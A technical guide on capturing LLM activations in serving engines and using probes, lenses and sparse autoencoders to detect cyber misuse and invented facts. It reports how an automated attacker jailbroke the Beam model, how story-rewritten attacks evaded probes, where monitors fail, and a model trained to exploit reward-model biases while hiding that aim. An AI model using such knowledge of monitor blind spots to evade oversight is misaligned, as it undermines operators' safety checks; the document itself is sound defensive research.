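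ProjectDMX's *DMI* reports that vLLM's tool adds 15 to 17 times as much overhead as DMI-Lib when processing prompts in batches of 16 to 32. This is the developers' own comparison, on one small model. For an occasional study of a few layers, vLLM's tool is probably good enough, and it needs no extra software.

### What capture costs

The published measurements come from the systems' own developers:

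| System | Measured by | Models and hardware | What it read | Baseline | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib, offline | Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B on an H100 | Seven values per layer | Hugging Face | 0.4–6.8% |
| PyTorch hooks, offline | Yu and colleagues | The same | The same | Hugging Face | 34–60% |
| DMI-Lib, online | Yu and colleagues | The same | Hidden states of every layer | vLLM 0.17 | About 6% |
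| ORIGAMI | Blum and colleagues | Four models of 8 to 123 billion parameters on two or eight A100s | Nine reading or steering tasks | vLLM 0.11.1 | 1.84% on average |
| Language Model Security Modules | Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B on an H100 | One layer, with scoring | vLLM 0.19 | Under 4% |
| vLLM-Lens | *vLLM-Lens* | OPT-30B on one GPU | One layer, all tokens | vLLM | About 20% |
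| Undercurrent | Khatri | GPT-2 on a laptop processor | Up to eight places | Hugging Face | Too small to measure |

Hugging Face's Transformers library is popular in research but slow at serving, and *vLLM-Lens* reports that it runs at roughly a tenth of vLLM's speed. Copying the same amount of data adds proportionally less time to a slow pass than to a fast one, so DMI-Lib's offline figures are a poor guide to the overhead on a vLLM server. DMI-Lib's online figure is more relevant, but it is an average for moderate traffic. At up to 16 requests a second, the time per token rose by less than 10%, for example from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds on Llama 3.1 8B.

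Differences of one or two percent are also hard to interpret. In Blum and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B sometimes ran slightly faster with a reading program than without one, because the extra code changed how data lined up in memory. Their average also combines tasks that only read activations with tasks that change them.

An operator can't infer much about production servers from Khatri's result. The baseline varied by about 5% between runs, and a laptop generates each token so slowly that the probes add little to the total time. Undercurrent also requires turning off vLLM's CUDA graphs, and based on Zhang and colleagues' measurements, that alone would cut throughput by at least half.

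There is little evidence on very large models. vLLM-Lens ran three probes on 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, in under four and a half minutes on 16 H100s. Capture therefore works at that size, but the developers did not report how long the same run takes without capture. The relative overhead may well be lower on larger models, because each pass takes longer while a probe's computation hardly grows. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the overhead fell from 3.6% on Qwen3-4B to between 0.6% and 1.4% on Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

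### Inline and asynchronous reading

A server can run a probe inline, making the model wait for the score before it continues. It can also run the probe asynchronously, queuing a copy of the activation for another thread to process while the model carries on. If a score must be ready before the user sees the next word, the operator has to run the probe inline or hold back the text until the score arrives. Asynchronous reading is enough for statistics and for alerts that a person will check later.

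Inline reading adds roughly the following time to each pass:

$$\Delta = m\,(t_{\text{copy}} + t_{\text{probe}})$$

where $m$ is the number of activations that the probes read in that pass. In Khatri's laptop test, a small neural-network probe took 0.16 milliseconds per activation. Eight of them added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of a 47-millisecond decode step.

On a busy GPU server, the same design could be far too slow. If 32 requests share a pass and each has eight probes, the probes must score 256 activations. At 0.16 milliseconds each, that would take 41 milliseconds, while Llama 3.1 8B needs about 7 milliseconds per token. Zhang and colleagues avoid this delay by scoring the whole batch in one GPU operation.

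A time limit caps the delay, but the operator has to decide what happens when a probe exceeds it. Letting the request continue is reasonable if the probe measures quality, but ending the request is safer if the probe is meant to stop dangerous answers.

Asynchronous reading has a different problem: a slow probe falls behind and its queue fills up. Khatri tested this with a probe that took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model needed for a token, and a queue with four places:

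| When the queue is full | Activations read | Activations lost | Time to last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the oldest | 479 | 529 | 2.67 s |
| Discard the newest | 503 | 505 | 2.69 s |
| Make the model wait | 1,008 | 0 | 5.96 s |
| No probe | – | – | 2.96 s |

Both ways of discarding activations kept the response as fast as it was without a probe, but the probe read only about half of the activations. That may be acceptable for an average over a long answer, but a probe meant to detect a short dangerous passage could miss it, so the operator should record how many activations the queue discards. Making the model wait doubled the response time, which is tolerable when collecting data but not when users are waiting.

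### Why a stop signal comes late

vLLM plans each pass as a whole and acts on cancelled requests only when it plans the next one, so an inline probe cannot end a request immediately. If the probe reads token 50 of an answer and signals a stop, vLLM will have produced at least one more token before it acts on the signal. Khatri tells operators to expect one extra token, or a few under heavy load. If the probe runs in a different process from the engine, the activations can also reach it up to one pass late.

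Making vLLM wait for the probe delays every request in the batch, because they all share the same forward pass. In a batch of 32, one user's slow probe would hold up the other 31 users.

Extra tokens do no harm if the user never receives them. A server can hold back each piece of text until the probes have checked it. At 20 milliseconds per token, holding back five tokens delays the answer by a tenth of a second. Zhang and colleagues' system holds back the answer until it is complete, which is safer but prevents users from reading along. The system also makes the stopping decision on the GPU, so it can force the model's end marker without waiting for vLLM's scheduler.

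Because vLLM works ahead, it sometimes processes a few tokens beyond the end of an answer and then discards them. vLLM-Lens removes the activations for those tokens from its record.

### Reading the wrong numbers

A capture program can also copy the wrong vector. In vLLM's version of Llama and similar models, a layer does not finish its last addition. It returns the MLP output and the residual stream separately, and the next layer adds them as part of a faster combined operation. A hook that simply takes the first item gets the MLP output. With invented numbers for a vector of length two:

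| What the layer returns | Numbers |
|---|---|
| First item: MLP output | (0.1, 0.3) |
| Second item: residual stream so far | (2.0, −1.0) |
| Hidden state after the layer: their sum | (2.1, −0.7) |

The wrong vector has the right length and plausible values, so nothing crashes. A probe trained on real hidden states would still return scores, but they would be meaningless. The operator might conclude that the probe doesn't work or, worse, that the traffic is harmless.

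Khatri's library adds the two items itself, immediately and in separate memory, because vLLM soon overwrites both originals. Khatri checks the result by running the same prompt through vLLM and Hugging Face at 32-bit precision and requiring the hidden states to agree to within 0.1% at every token. Taking the MLP output by mistake would produce an error about as large as the hidden state. An operator can run the same check on a few prompts after every engine upgrade.

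vLLM's extraction tool returns the last layer's hidden states before the final normalisation, which rescales each vector. If a researcher trained a probe on normalised states, the operator has to apply that normalisation to the extracted states before running the probe on them.

A hook can also change the numbers it records. Engines often fuse several operations into one kernel, which keeps intermediate results at 32-bit precision. To copy an intermediate result, the engine has to split the kernel and write the result to memory, usually in a 16-bit format. In the common bfloat16 format, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so 1.003 is rounded to 1, and the model continues from the rounded number.

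Yu and colleagues tested whether copying activations changes the output of Qwen3-0.6B in vLLM. Copying the residual stream, the values or the MLP output left the model's output bit-for-bit identical. Copying queries and keys changed it at 16-bit precision but not at 32-bit precision. The changes are small, but they can alter which token is chosen when two are nearly tied, so an operator who switches on such a hook may get different answers from the same prompts. Splitting a kernel also slows inference somewhat, and in ORIGAMI the kernel stays split even when the reading program is off.

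Even a correct hook can give different scores for the same prompt, because rounding depends on which other requests share the batch. Zhang and colleagues submitted every prompt twice. With standard kernels, the two copies led to different decisions in 0.8 to 6.3% of pairs, depending on the test. In vLLM's batch-invariant mode, the decisions matched in all 5,964 pairs.

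## Probes: turning activations into a score

The numbers in a hidden state tell an operator nothing until a program interprets them. A linear probe does this by multiplying each number by a learned weight and adding up the results:

$$s_t = w^\top h_t + b, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_t}}$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state at token $t$, $w$ is an equally long list of weights, $b$ is a constant and $s_t$ is the raw score. The second formula converts the raw score into $p_t$, a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a hidden state has only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (1.5, −1, 0.4) and $b$ is −2.2. The raw score is then 3 + 1 + 0.2 − 2.2 = 2, and $p_t$ is 0.88.

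A linear probe's weights define a direction, and its score measures how far the hidden state lies along it. The probe therefore works only if hidden states shift in a consistent direction when the property is present. An MLP probe computes the score with a small neural network, so it can also detect patterns that no single direction captures.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe needs about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token, while the model itself needs about 16 billion. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested linear probes on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the probed model's size.

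### Combining the scores of many tokens

The probe produces a score for every token, but the operator needs one decision per request or answer. Suppose 20 tokens of a prompt ask for help with a cyberattack and score +4 each, while all other tokens score −2. The overall score depends on how the operator combines them:

| Rule | The 20 tokens alone | In a prompt of 1,000 tokens | In a prompt of 1 million tokens |
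|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.0 | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Attention | 4.0 | 2.5 | −2.0 |
| Highest moving average | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Maximum | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Averaging over tokens works well for short inputs because it evens out random errors in single tokens. In a long input, the many harmless tokens dilute the effect of the harmful ones on the average.

An attention probe learns which tokens should count for more. It has two lists of weights, $q$ for a token's importance and $v$ for its score:

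$$s = \frac{\sum_j e^{q^\top h_j}\; v^\top h_j}{\sum_j e^{q^\top h_j}}$$

In the table, each harmful token counts 148 times as much as a harmless one. Together, the harmful tokens outweigh 980 harmless tokens but not a million.

Using the highest token score as the score for the whole prompt never dilutes a harmful passage, but false alarms become more likely as the prompt gets longer. If one harmless token in 10,000 gets a high score by accident, a 1,000-token prompt has about a 10% chance of a false alarm, and a 100,000-token prompt is almost certain to cause one.

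A moving average is a compromise. It updates a running value at every token:

$$a_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha)\,a_{j-1}$$

The probe then takes the highest value that $a_j$ reaches. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and an alarm threshold of 2, a single +4 among tokens at −2 causes no alarm because it raises the average only to 1, but two in a row raise it to 2.5. This rule suits long inputs in which a harmful passage lasts for at least several tokens.

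A recurrent probe keeps a vector $m_t$ as its memory and updates it in a similar way. In the minGRU, a simple recurrent network, the update is

$$m_t = (1-g_t)\odot m_{t-1} + g_t\odot \tilde m_t$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The probe computes both the new content $\tilde m_t$ and the gate $g_t$, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, from the current token. The gate plays the role of $\alpha$, except that training teaches the probe to open it for informative tokens and keep it nearly closed for filler. The probe can therefore retain evidence from a much earlier message, which makes it suitable for long sessions with an agent. The work per token stays the same however long the session gets.

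### Training, labels and the threshold

To train a probe, an operator collects conversations with labels, replays them through the model and saves the hidden states of one layer, often near the middle. A program then adjusts the probe's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

$$\ell = -y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

The label $y$ is 1 for harmful text and 0 for harmless text. A score of 0.88 gives a loss of 0.13 if the text is harmful and 2.13 if it is harmless. The language model's own weights don't change.

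The operator then chooses a threshold using conversations held out from training. To flag at most 5% of 1,000 harmless conversations, the operator sorts their scores and puts the threshold between the 50th and 51st highest. Choosing it on the training data would make the probe look more accurate than it is, because the probe was fitted to those examples. The operator then uses a third set of conversations to measure how well the probe works at the chosen threshold.

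Some mistakes cost more than others, and the threshold can take this into account. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, minimised a weighted average of the error rates $e_i$ on several datasets:

$$\text{weighted error} = \frac{\sum_i c_i e_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

The weight $c_i$ was 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions. Attacks are rare, so the Google DeepMind team was willing to miss some to avoid flagging ordinary users.

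### Why Gemini's probes failed on long prompts

Kramár and colleagues built their probes to detect requests for cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini is a closed model, but an operator can build the same kinds of probe for an open-weight one. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. They made the long attack prompts by putting a harmful request before, after or in the middle of large amounts of ordinary code.

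| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error on all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0% | 3.5% |
| Attention in short windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The mean and the attention probe failed because of dilution. The redesigned probe computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest:

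$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}, \qquad s = \max_t \bar v_t$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is a token's attention weight and $v_j$ is its score. Even a million harmless tokens elsewhere in the prompt cannot change the score of the window that contains the attack.

Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. An operator whose users send only short messages can avoid both redesigning the probe and paying to train it on long prompts.

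A probe's design affected its error much more than its random starting point did. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 starting points. Picking the best start on held-out data typically reduced the weighted error by about 0.3 percentage points, while the best design's error was 3.9 points below the mean's.

The redesigned probe still flagged 6.7% of legitimate security questions, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, but only 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. It also missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text monitor, missed 21% of those rewritten attacks but flagged 14% of the legitimate security questions.

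### The Iris Cyber Probe

In a coding agent's long session, the operator also has to know which step was harmful. Reflection AI designed the Iris Cyber Probe for this purpose. The probe reads activations from Beam, the company's 501-billion-parameter model. Reflection released Beam's weights on 16 October 2026 (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). The forecasting company FutureSearch gives the licence as Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. Any operator with enough hardware can therefore capture the activations that the probe needs. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, refer to instructions for connecting the probe to SGLang and vLLM but do not say whether the trained probe is available.

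#### Labelling a session step by step

The training data consisted of 52,387 sessions with about 2.1 billion tokens. More than half came from real deployments, some came from specialist vendors, and the rest came from an automated attacker. The attacker was a language model that could send messages, change the results of the target's tool calls and return to an earlier point in the conversation. It got Beam to comply with 84 of 100 harmful requests within 256 queries per task.

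A language model divided each session into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. A language-model judge then answered a fixed series of policy questions about each chunk. When an answer was uncertain, the judge moved on to more specific questions or followed both possible answers. It labelled the chunk only if every path led to the same verdict. This produced about a million labelled chunks.

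The probe takes the 5,120 numbers that enter one layer of Beam, compresses them to 64 features and passes these to a minGRU with a memory of 128 numbers. It has about 350,000 parameters in total. Training gives most weight to the tokens in a chunk with the highest scores:

$$L = \sum_{t} \alpha_t\,\ell_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t/0.1}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/0.1}}$$

A token whose score is 0.3 higher than another's counts about 20 times as much. The probe only has to give a few tokens a high score in a harmful chunk, while training on harmless chunks pushes down the highest score, which is the one most likely to cause a false alarm.

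Alfano and colleagues also trained probes with one label per session to see what the chunk labels contributed. They measured the results with a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. In one matched pair, the probe trained on chunk labels scored 0.90 at identifying harmful requests, against 0.64 for the probe trained on session labels. The session-label probe was slightly better at detecting whether a session contained any harm, scoring 0.96 against 0.95.

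#### What the probe found

The test covered 6,282 further sessions. Alfano and colleagues set every monitor's threshold to flag about 5% of harmless sessions in the held-out data. Three open-weight models served as text monitors:

| Monitor | Harmful chunks found | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful sessions found | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 93.1% | 10.83% | 94.1% | 5.44% |
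| MLP probe without memory | 83.3% | 8.74% | 92.7% | 5.27% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 7.21% | 92.6% | 5.85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.6% | 5.11% | 90.7% | 5.27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.0% | 3.47% | 85.8% | 4.75% |

Iris found many more harmful chunks than Kimi K3 but was only 1.5 points ahead on whole sessions. It also flagged more harmless chunks, which explains part of its lead on chunks, but over the same range of false-positive rates it still scored 0.88 to Kimi K3's 0.78. The probe is therefore most useful to an operator who wants to stop a particular tool call. For an operator who reviews accounts after a bad session, it is only slightly more accurate, and its main advantage is its lower cost.

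The comparison also favoured the probe, Iris, because it had learned from a million labels produced by the same judge that labelled the test. The text monitors had only a written policy and one call per chunk, with little reasoning. But some of Iris's apparent false alarms may have been correct. It flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful sessions, and when the researchers read these, many seemed harmful. In entirely harmless sessions, it flagged 0.8% of chunks.

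The timing of alerts limits what an operator can prevent. In 1,586 of the 2,828 harmful sessions, the first alert came during the first harmful chunk, and in 279 it came earlier. In 795 (28%), it came only in a later chunk, and 168 had no alert.

#### Other traffic, other results

The harmless sessions in the main test were harder to distinguish from misuse than ordinary coding sessions are. At the same threshold, Iris flagged 18 of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, or 0.56%. The text monitors flagged at most 0.09%, although they evaluated whole sessions and used their own thresholds.

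Iris lost its lead on isolated requests. Alfano and colleagues used 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless ones from CyberSecEval, a public benchmark. Iris found 78.7% of the harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 found 75.5% and flagged only 2.9%. Over the range of false-positive rates up to 10%, all three text monitors did better than Iris. The probe is therefore less attractive for a chatbot that mostly answers single questions.

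An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan had made 15,507 attacks on Beam, of which 1,282 succeeded. When the researchers replayed the successful attacks, Iris flagged 1,171 before the answer began and another 24 during it. The remaining 87 went unflagged, so the share of attacks that succeeded without an alert fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacking program had never seen the probe's reactions, so an attacker who can observe them might evade it more often.

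#### Speed

For the speed tests, Beam ran in SGLang on four NVIDIA B300 GPUs, and users received each token only after the probe had scored it. These are the results with 64 simultaneous users:

| Where the probe ran | Loss of output throughput | Median time to complete a response |
|---|---|---|
| No probe | – | 3.16 s |
| On one of the four GPUs | 4.8% | 3.72 s |
| On a fifth GPU | 0.6% | 3.50 s |

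Most operators are better off having the probe share a GPU, although sharing raised the median time to first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on a fifth GPU almost eliminated the loss of throughput, but it required a quarter more hardware, so output per GPU fell by about 20%.

### The base-rate sum

When misuse is rare, even a false-positive rate of 0.56% produces mostly false alerts. With 10 harmful sessions among 100,000 a day, the probe raises about 560 false alerts and at most 10 true ones. If $\pi$ is the share of sessions that are harmful, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that are true is

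$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

Less than 2% of flagged users would be guilty, so automatically banning them all would punish more than 50 innocent people for each guilty one. If every session were as hard to judge as those in Iris's main test, which had a false-positive rate of 5.44%, there would be about 5,400 false alerts.

A second check can remove most false alarms. In a cascade, a cheap detector screens everything and passes some cases to a more expensive one. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds, accepting prompts with very low scores, flagging those with very high scores and sending the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone also had a lower error than Flash. According to the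 research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier*, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use cascades that start with a probe.

When harm is this rare, the operator should send the sessions with the highest scores to the language model too, because many of those are also harmless. The following estimate combines Iris's results with error rates that Kramár and colleagues measured for two Gemini models as text monitors. It uses their false-positive rates on legitimate security questions (14.1% for Flash and 6.7% for Pro), because the harmless sessions that a probe flags probably resemble those more than ordinary conversation. Reviewing an alert takes five minutes:

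| Daily alerts from | False | True | Share true | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris alone | 560 | 9.4 | 1.7% | 47 hours |
| Iris, then Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79 | 8.6 | 10% | 7.3 hours |
| Iris, then Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38 | 7.9 | 17% | 3.8 hours |
| Iris alone, stricter threshold | 90 | 8.0 | 8% | 8.2 hours |

The language model reads about 570 sessions instead of 100,000, so the second stage adds little compute. Using Flash as the second stage cuts the number of sessions staff have to read to about one seventh, and using Pro cuts it to about one twelfth, but the service misses roughly one more harmful session a day. The second stage cannot recover anything the probe missed, which is a reason to set the probe's threshold fairly low.

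The last row shows results for a stricter threshold that Alfano and colleagues tested, meant to flag 1% of harmless held-out sessions. At that setting, Iris flagged 0.09% of ordinary coding sessions and found 80% of harmful sessions in the main test. This saves almost as much staff time as adding Flash as a second stage, without needing a second model. But the 0.09% represents only three sessions, so the true false-alert rate could easily be twice as high.

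### Detecting invented facts

The same method can detect factual errors. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso et al., 2025) trained probes to recognise invented names, dates and citations in long answers, using web searches to label which ones the model had made up. If a model writes that a barge sank in 1911 under Captain Josef Huber, and no such captain existed, the tokens of the name get the label "invented". The probe learns from these labels to score each token as the model writes it.

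Semantic entropy, the natural baseline, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probes had an AUROC of 90%, compared with 71% for semantic entropy, and they need no extra samples. The probes also helped identify wrong answers to mathematics problems, although their training labels covered only names, dates and similar details.

An operator serving long factual answers could use such a probe to highlight doubtful names or choose which citations to check. The probe would be less reliable when every name in a sentence is real but the claim is false, for example when the sentence reverses which company sued the other. Token probabilities are easier to start with because they require no labels.

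### Do probes generalise?

High accuracy on familiar data may show only that a probe has learned surface patterns in its training data. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), Cheng Wang and colleagues found that probes for malicious prompts could exceed 98% accuracy on data like their training set but failed on other data. They attributed this to the probes' reliance on trigger words and typical ways of phrasing instructions. A probe with this flaw might flag "How do I kill a Python process?" and miss a politely worded request to empty someone's bank account.

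*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) uses prompted probing, which adds a short instruction after the user's message and reads the hidden state at the end of that instruction. The instruction might, for example, ask the model to classify the input as malicious or benign. The engine adds it to a temporary branch of the key-value cache and then discards the branch, so the user's answer doesn't change. The paper's main instruction is only 29 tokens long.

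They used 13 public datasets and always tested the probe on a dataset that it had not seen in training. In earlier work by Fomin, malicious-prompt classifiers lost 8 to 16 points of AUROC under this kind of test. These are the average changes from adding an instruction:

| Added text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| "Classify as malicious or benign" | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |
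| "Classify as A or B" | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |

The meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as the real ones, so the gain comes mainly from asking for a classification. Qwen's probe had little room to improve because its score was already close to the maximum. Most of the attention-based and maximum-based probes tested also improved.

David and Fomin argue that their result answers the objection about trigger words, because the A/B instruction contains no attack-related words. The improvement therefore does not depend on such words in the instruction, but the probe could still be relying on trigger words in the user's message. They leave the objection about phrasing open and do not claim that the probe detects actual harmfulness.

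The objection also applies to text monitors. In the tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged legitimate security questions twice as often as the redesigned probe did. The test set for any monitor should therefore include harmless messages full of alarming words and harmful messages without any. At least one group of test messages should come from a source the operator did not use for training.

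### Training a probe without a large labelled corpus

Most operators don't have a million labelled chunks, but they can reuse conversations from other models. A label such as "asks for stolen passwords" describes the text, so the operator can replay that text through its own model to obtain the activations. In one of Alfano and colleagues' tests, a probe trained on Beam's activations from replayed DeepSeek V4.1 sessions scored 0.90 on Beam's own sessions. A probe trained on Beam's own sessions scored 0.93.

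Training on artificial conversations alone works less well than including real ones. A version of Iris trained only on sessions from the automated attacker scored 0.94 on new sessions of the same kind but 0.70 on sessions from deployments and vendors. With a training set of similar size that included real sessions, the score on deployment and vendor sessions rose to 0.84. An operator who has only artificial examples should add real conversations, including harmless ones, as soon as possible.

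A simple probe is the sensible choice for a small dataset. With 10,000 labelled chunks, the MLP probe without memory did about as well as the recurrent one, which did better only with more data. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) recommends prompted probing for operators who can spare a little extra compute, because it makes better use of few labels.

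A probe can be built from a single pair of examples. In an older experiment, Anthropic gave a model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answers yes and no, and used the difference between the two activations as the probe's direction. The probe almost perfectly recognised inputs that triggered a behaviour researchers had deliberately trained into the model. Anthropic left open whether this would work for behaviour that arises naturally, and the experiment did not test requests for misuse.

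With a few thousand labelled examples, an operator can realistically train a probe for one narrow category, such as requests for phishing emails, and use it to select sessions for a text monitor. Blocking users automatically requires much better evidence. The false-positive rate is easy to measure because ordinary traffic is almost entirely harmless. If none of 3,217 harmless sessions triggers an alert, the operator can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.12%. Recall is harder to measure. If a probe finds 9 of 10 harmful test cases, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%. The operator should therefore spend much of its labelling time on harmful test cases.

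### Retesting after the model changes

A probe is fitted to one version of one model. If fine-tuning or quantisation changes a hidden state by $\delta$, the score of a linear probe changes by $w^\top\delta$. Small rounding errors in different directions mostly cancel out, but a consistent shift along the probe's direction changes every score by the same amount, which has the same effect as moving the threshold. If every score rises by 0.5, for example, many harmless sessions that used to fall just below the threshold will trigger alerts.

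The published tests do little to help operators predict the size of this effect. Alfano and colleagues ran their speed tests with 4-bit weights but did not compare the probe's accuracy at different precisions or test the probe on a fine-tuned version of Beam. An operator who trains Beam on company data and compresses it cannot assume that Iris will still find 94% of harmful sessions.

The retest is cheap if the operator has kept the token records of the test conversations. The operator replays them through the changed model, scores them with the old probe and compares the results:

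| Result | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Scores and error rates are almost unchanged | Keep the probe and the threshold |
| Scores have shifted, but harmful sessions still rank above harmless ones | Choose a new threshold on held-out data |
| Harmful and harmless sessions overlap more than before | Retrain the probe on activations from the changed model |

The operator should check the probe separately on short and long inputs, and on requests and answers, because an average can hide a failure in one group. In a cascade, the operator should also check the share of sessions that reach the second stage, since a small shift in scores can double the language model's workload.

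A model may answer differently after fine-tuning, so in addition to replaying old conversations, the operator should send the test requests to the new model, label its answers and measure the probe's recall on them. If the model used to refuse requests for malware and now complies, the old conversations contain only refusals.

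## Features and verbal descriptions of activations

An operator can train a probe only for a property that someone has already named and labelled, and nobody has a label ready when a fine-tuned model unexpectedly starts answering English questions in Russian. Three other tools are more general. A lens turns a hidden state into a list of likely words, a sparse autoencoder splits it into features, and a verbaliser, which is a second language model, describes it in sentences.

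### Lenses

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, takes the step that turns the last layer's hidden state into logits, applies it to an earlier layer and lists the $k$ tokens with the highest scores:

$$\text{LL}_k(h_\ell) = \text{top}_k\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\bigr)$$

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step, and $W_U$ is a matrix with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens needs no training, but it works only if layer $\ell$ represents "Danube" the same way the last layer does. Early layers often don't, so the list makes no sense.

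The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this difference. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it at Anthropic in July. They measured how a small change in one layer's hidden state affects the final hidden state at the same token and at every later one, then averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

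Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, which in the last layer are the scores for "Rhine" and "Danube". If layer 20 holds (1, 0), the logit lens puts "Rhine" first. But if the later layers usually swap the two numbers, $J_{20}$ swaps them too, and the J-lens correctly puts "Danube" first.

In one example from Gurnee and colleagues, a user mentions taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that the pain is gone. At the word "is", before the model begins its answer, the top J-lens words include "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With a standard dose of 1,000 milligrams, the top words are "safely", "safe" and "maximum".

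A harder test used a model that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models (programs that score answers during training), such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and to hide this objective from users. The words "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the top 25 in the J-lens at the start of the model's answers, even to questions like "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared for a comparison model without the objective, and the logit lens showed neither word for the model with the objective.

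The J-lens produces mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few it mainly shows the next token. It lists only single tokens, so it may miss a concept whose name takes several, a problem that *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses. The lens also averages over contexts, so if a direction in the hidden state makes "Danube" more likely in half of them and less likely in the other half, the two effects cancel. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, 2026) shows that the method favours directions whose effects are consistent.

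For Qwen3-8B, a J-lens reading of one layer takes about 1.3 billion arithmetic operations per token, roughly 8% of the model's own computation. Most of that is the multiplication by $W_U$. This is little enough computation for studying stored conversations, though far more than a linear probe uses.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns its own dictionary instead of using the model's vocabulary. Its encoder turns the hidden state $h$ into a much longer list of features $f$, and its decoder rebuilds the hidden state from them:

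$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature contributes to the hidden state. Training minimises

$$L = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises large or numerous feature values. The directions have a fixed length, so training cannot reduce the second penalty simply by shrinking the feature values and lengthening the directions to compensate.

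For example, suppose three features have the directions (1, 0) for "river", (0, 1) for "Austria" and (0.6, 0.8) for "Danube". The decoder can rebuild the hidden state (3, 4) exactly from 3 units of "river" and 4 of "Austria", or from 5 units of "Danube" alone. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single, more specific feature, "Danube". Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the features with the largest values.

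Training does not give the features names, so a person or a language model has to label each one by reading the passages in which it was most active and guessing what they have in common. If the passages are all questions about the Danube, the Rhine and the Elbe, the feature may stand for rivers or for geography quiz questions. An operator should test the label on new text before relying on it.

#### Serving cost

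A sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B has about 268 million weights. Running the encoder takes about 268 million operations per token, over 30,000 times as many as a linear probe. In Blum and colleagues' tests of ORIGAMI, the slowdown varied between four models:

| Layers with a sparse autoencoder | Increase in average time between tokens |
|---|---|
| One | 2.6–9.1% |
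| Five | 13.5–42.8% |

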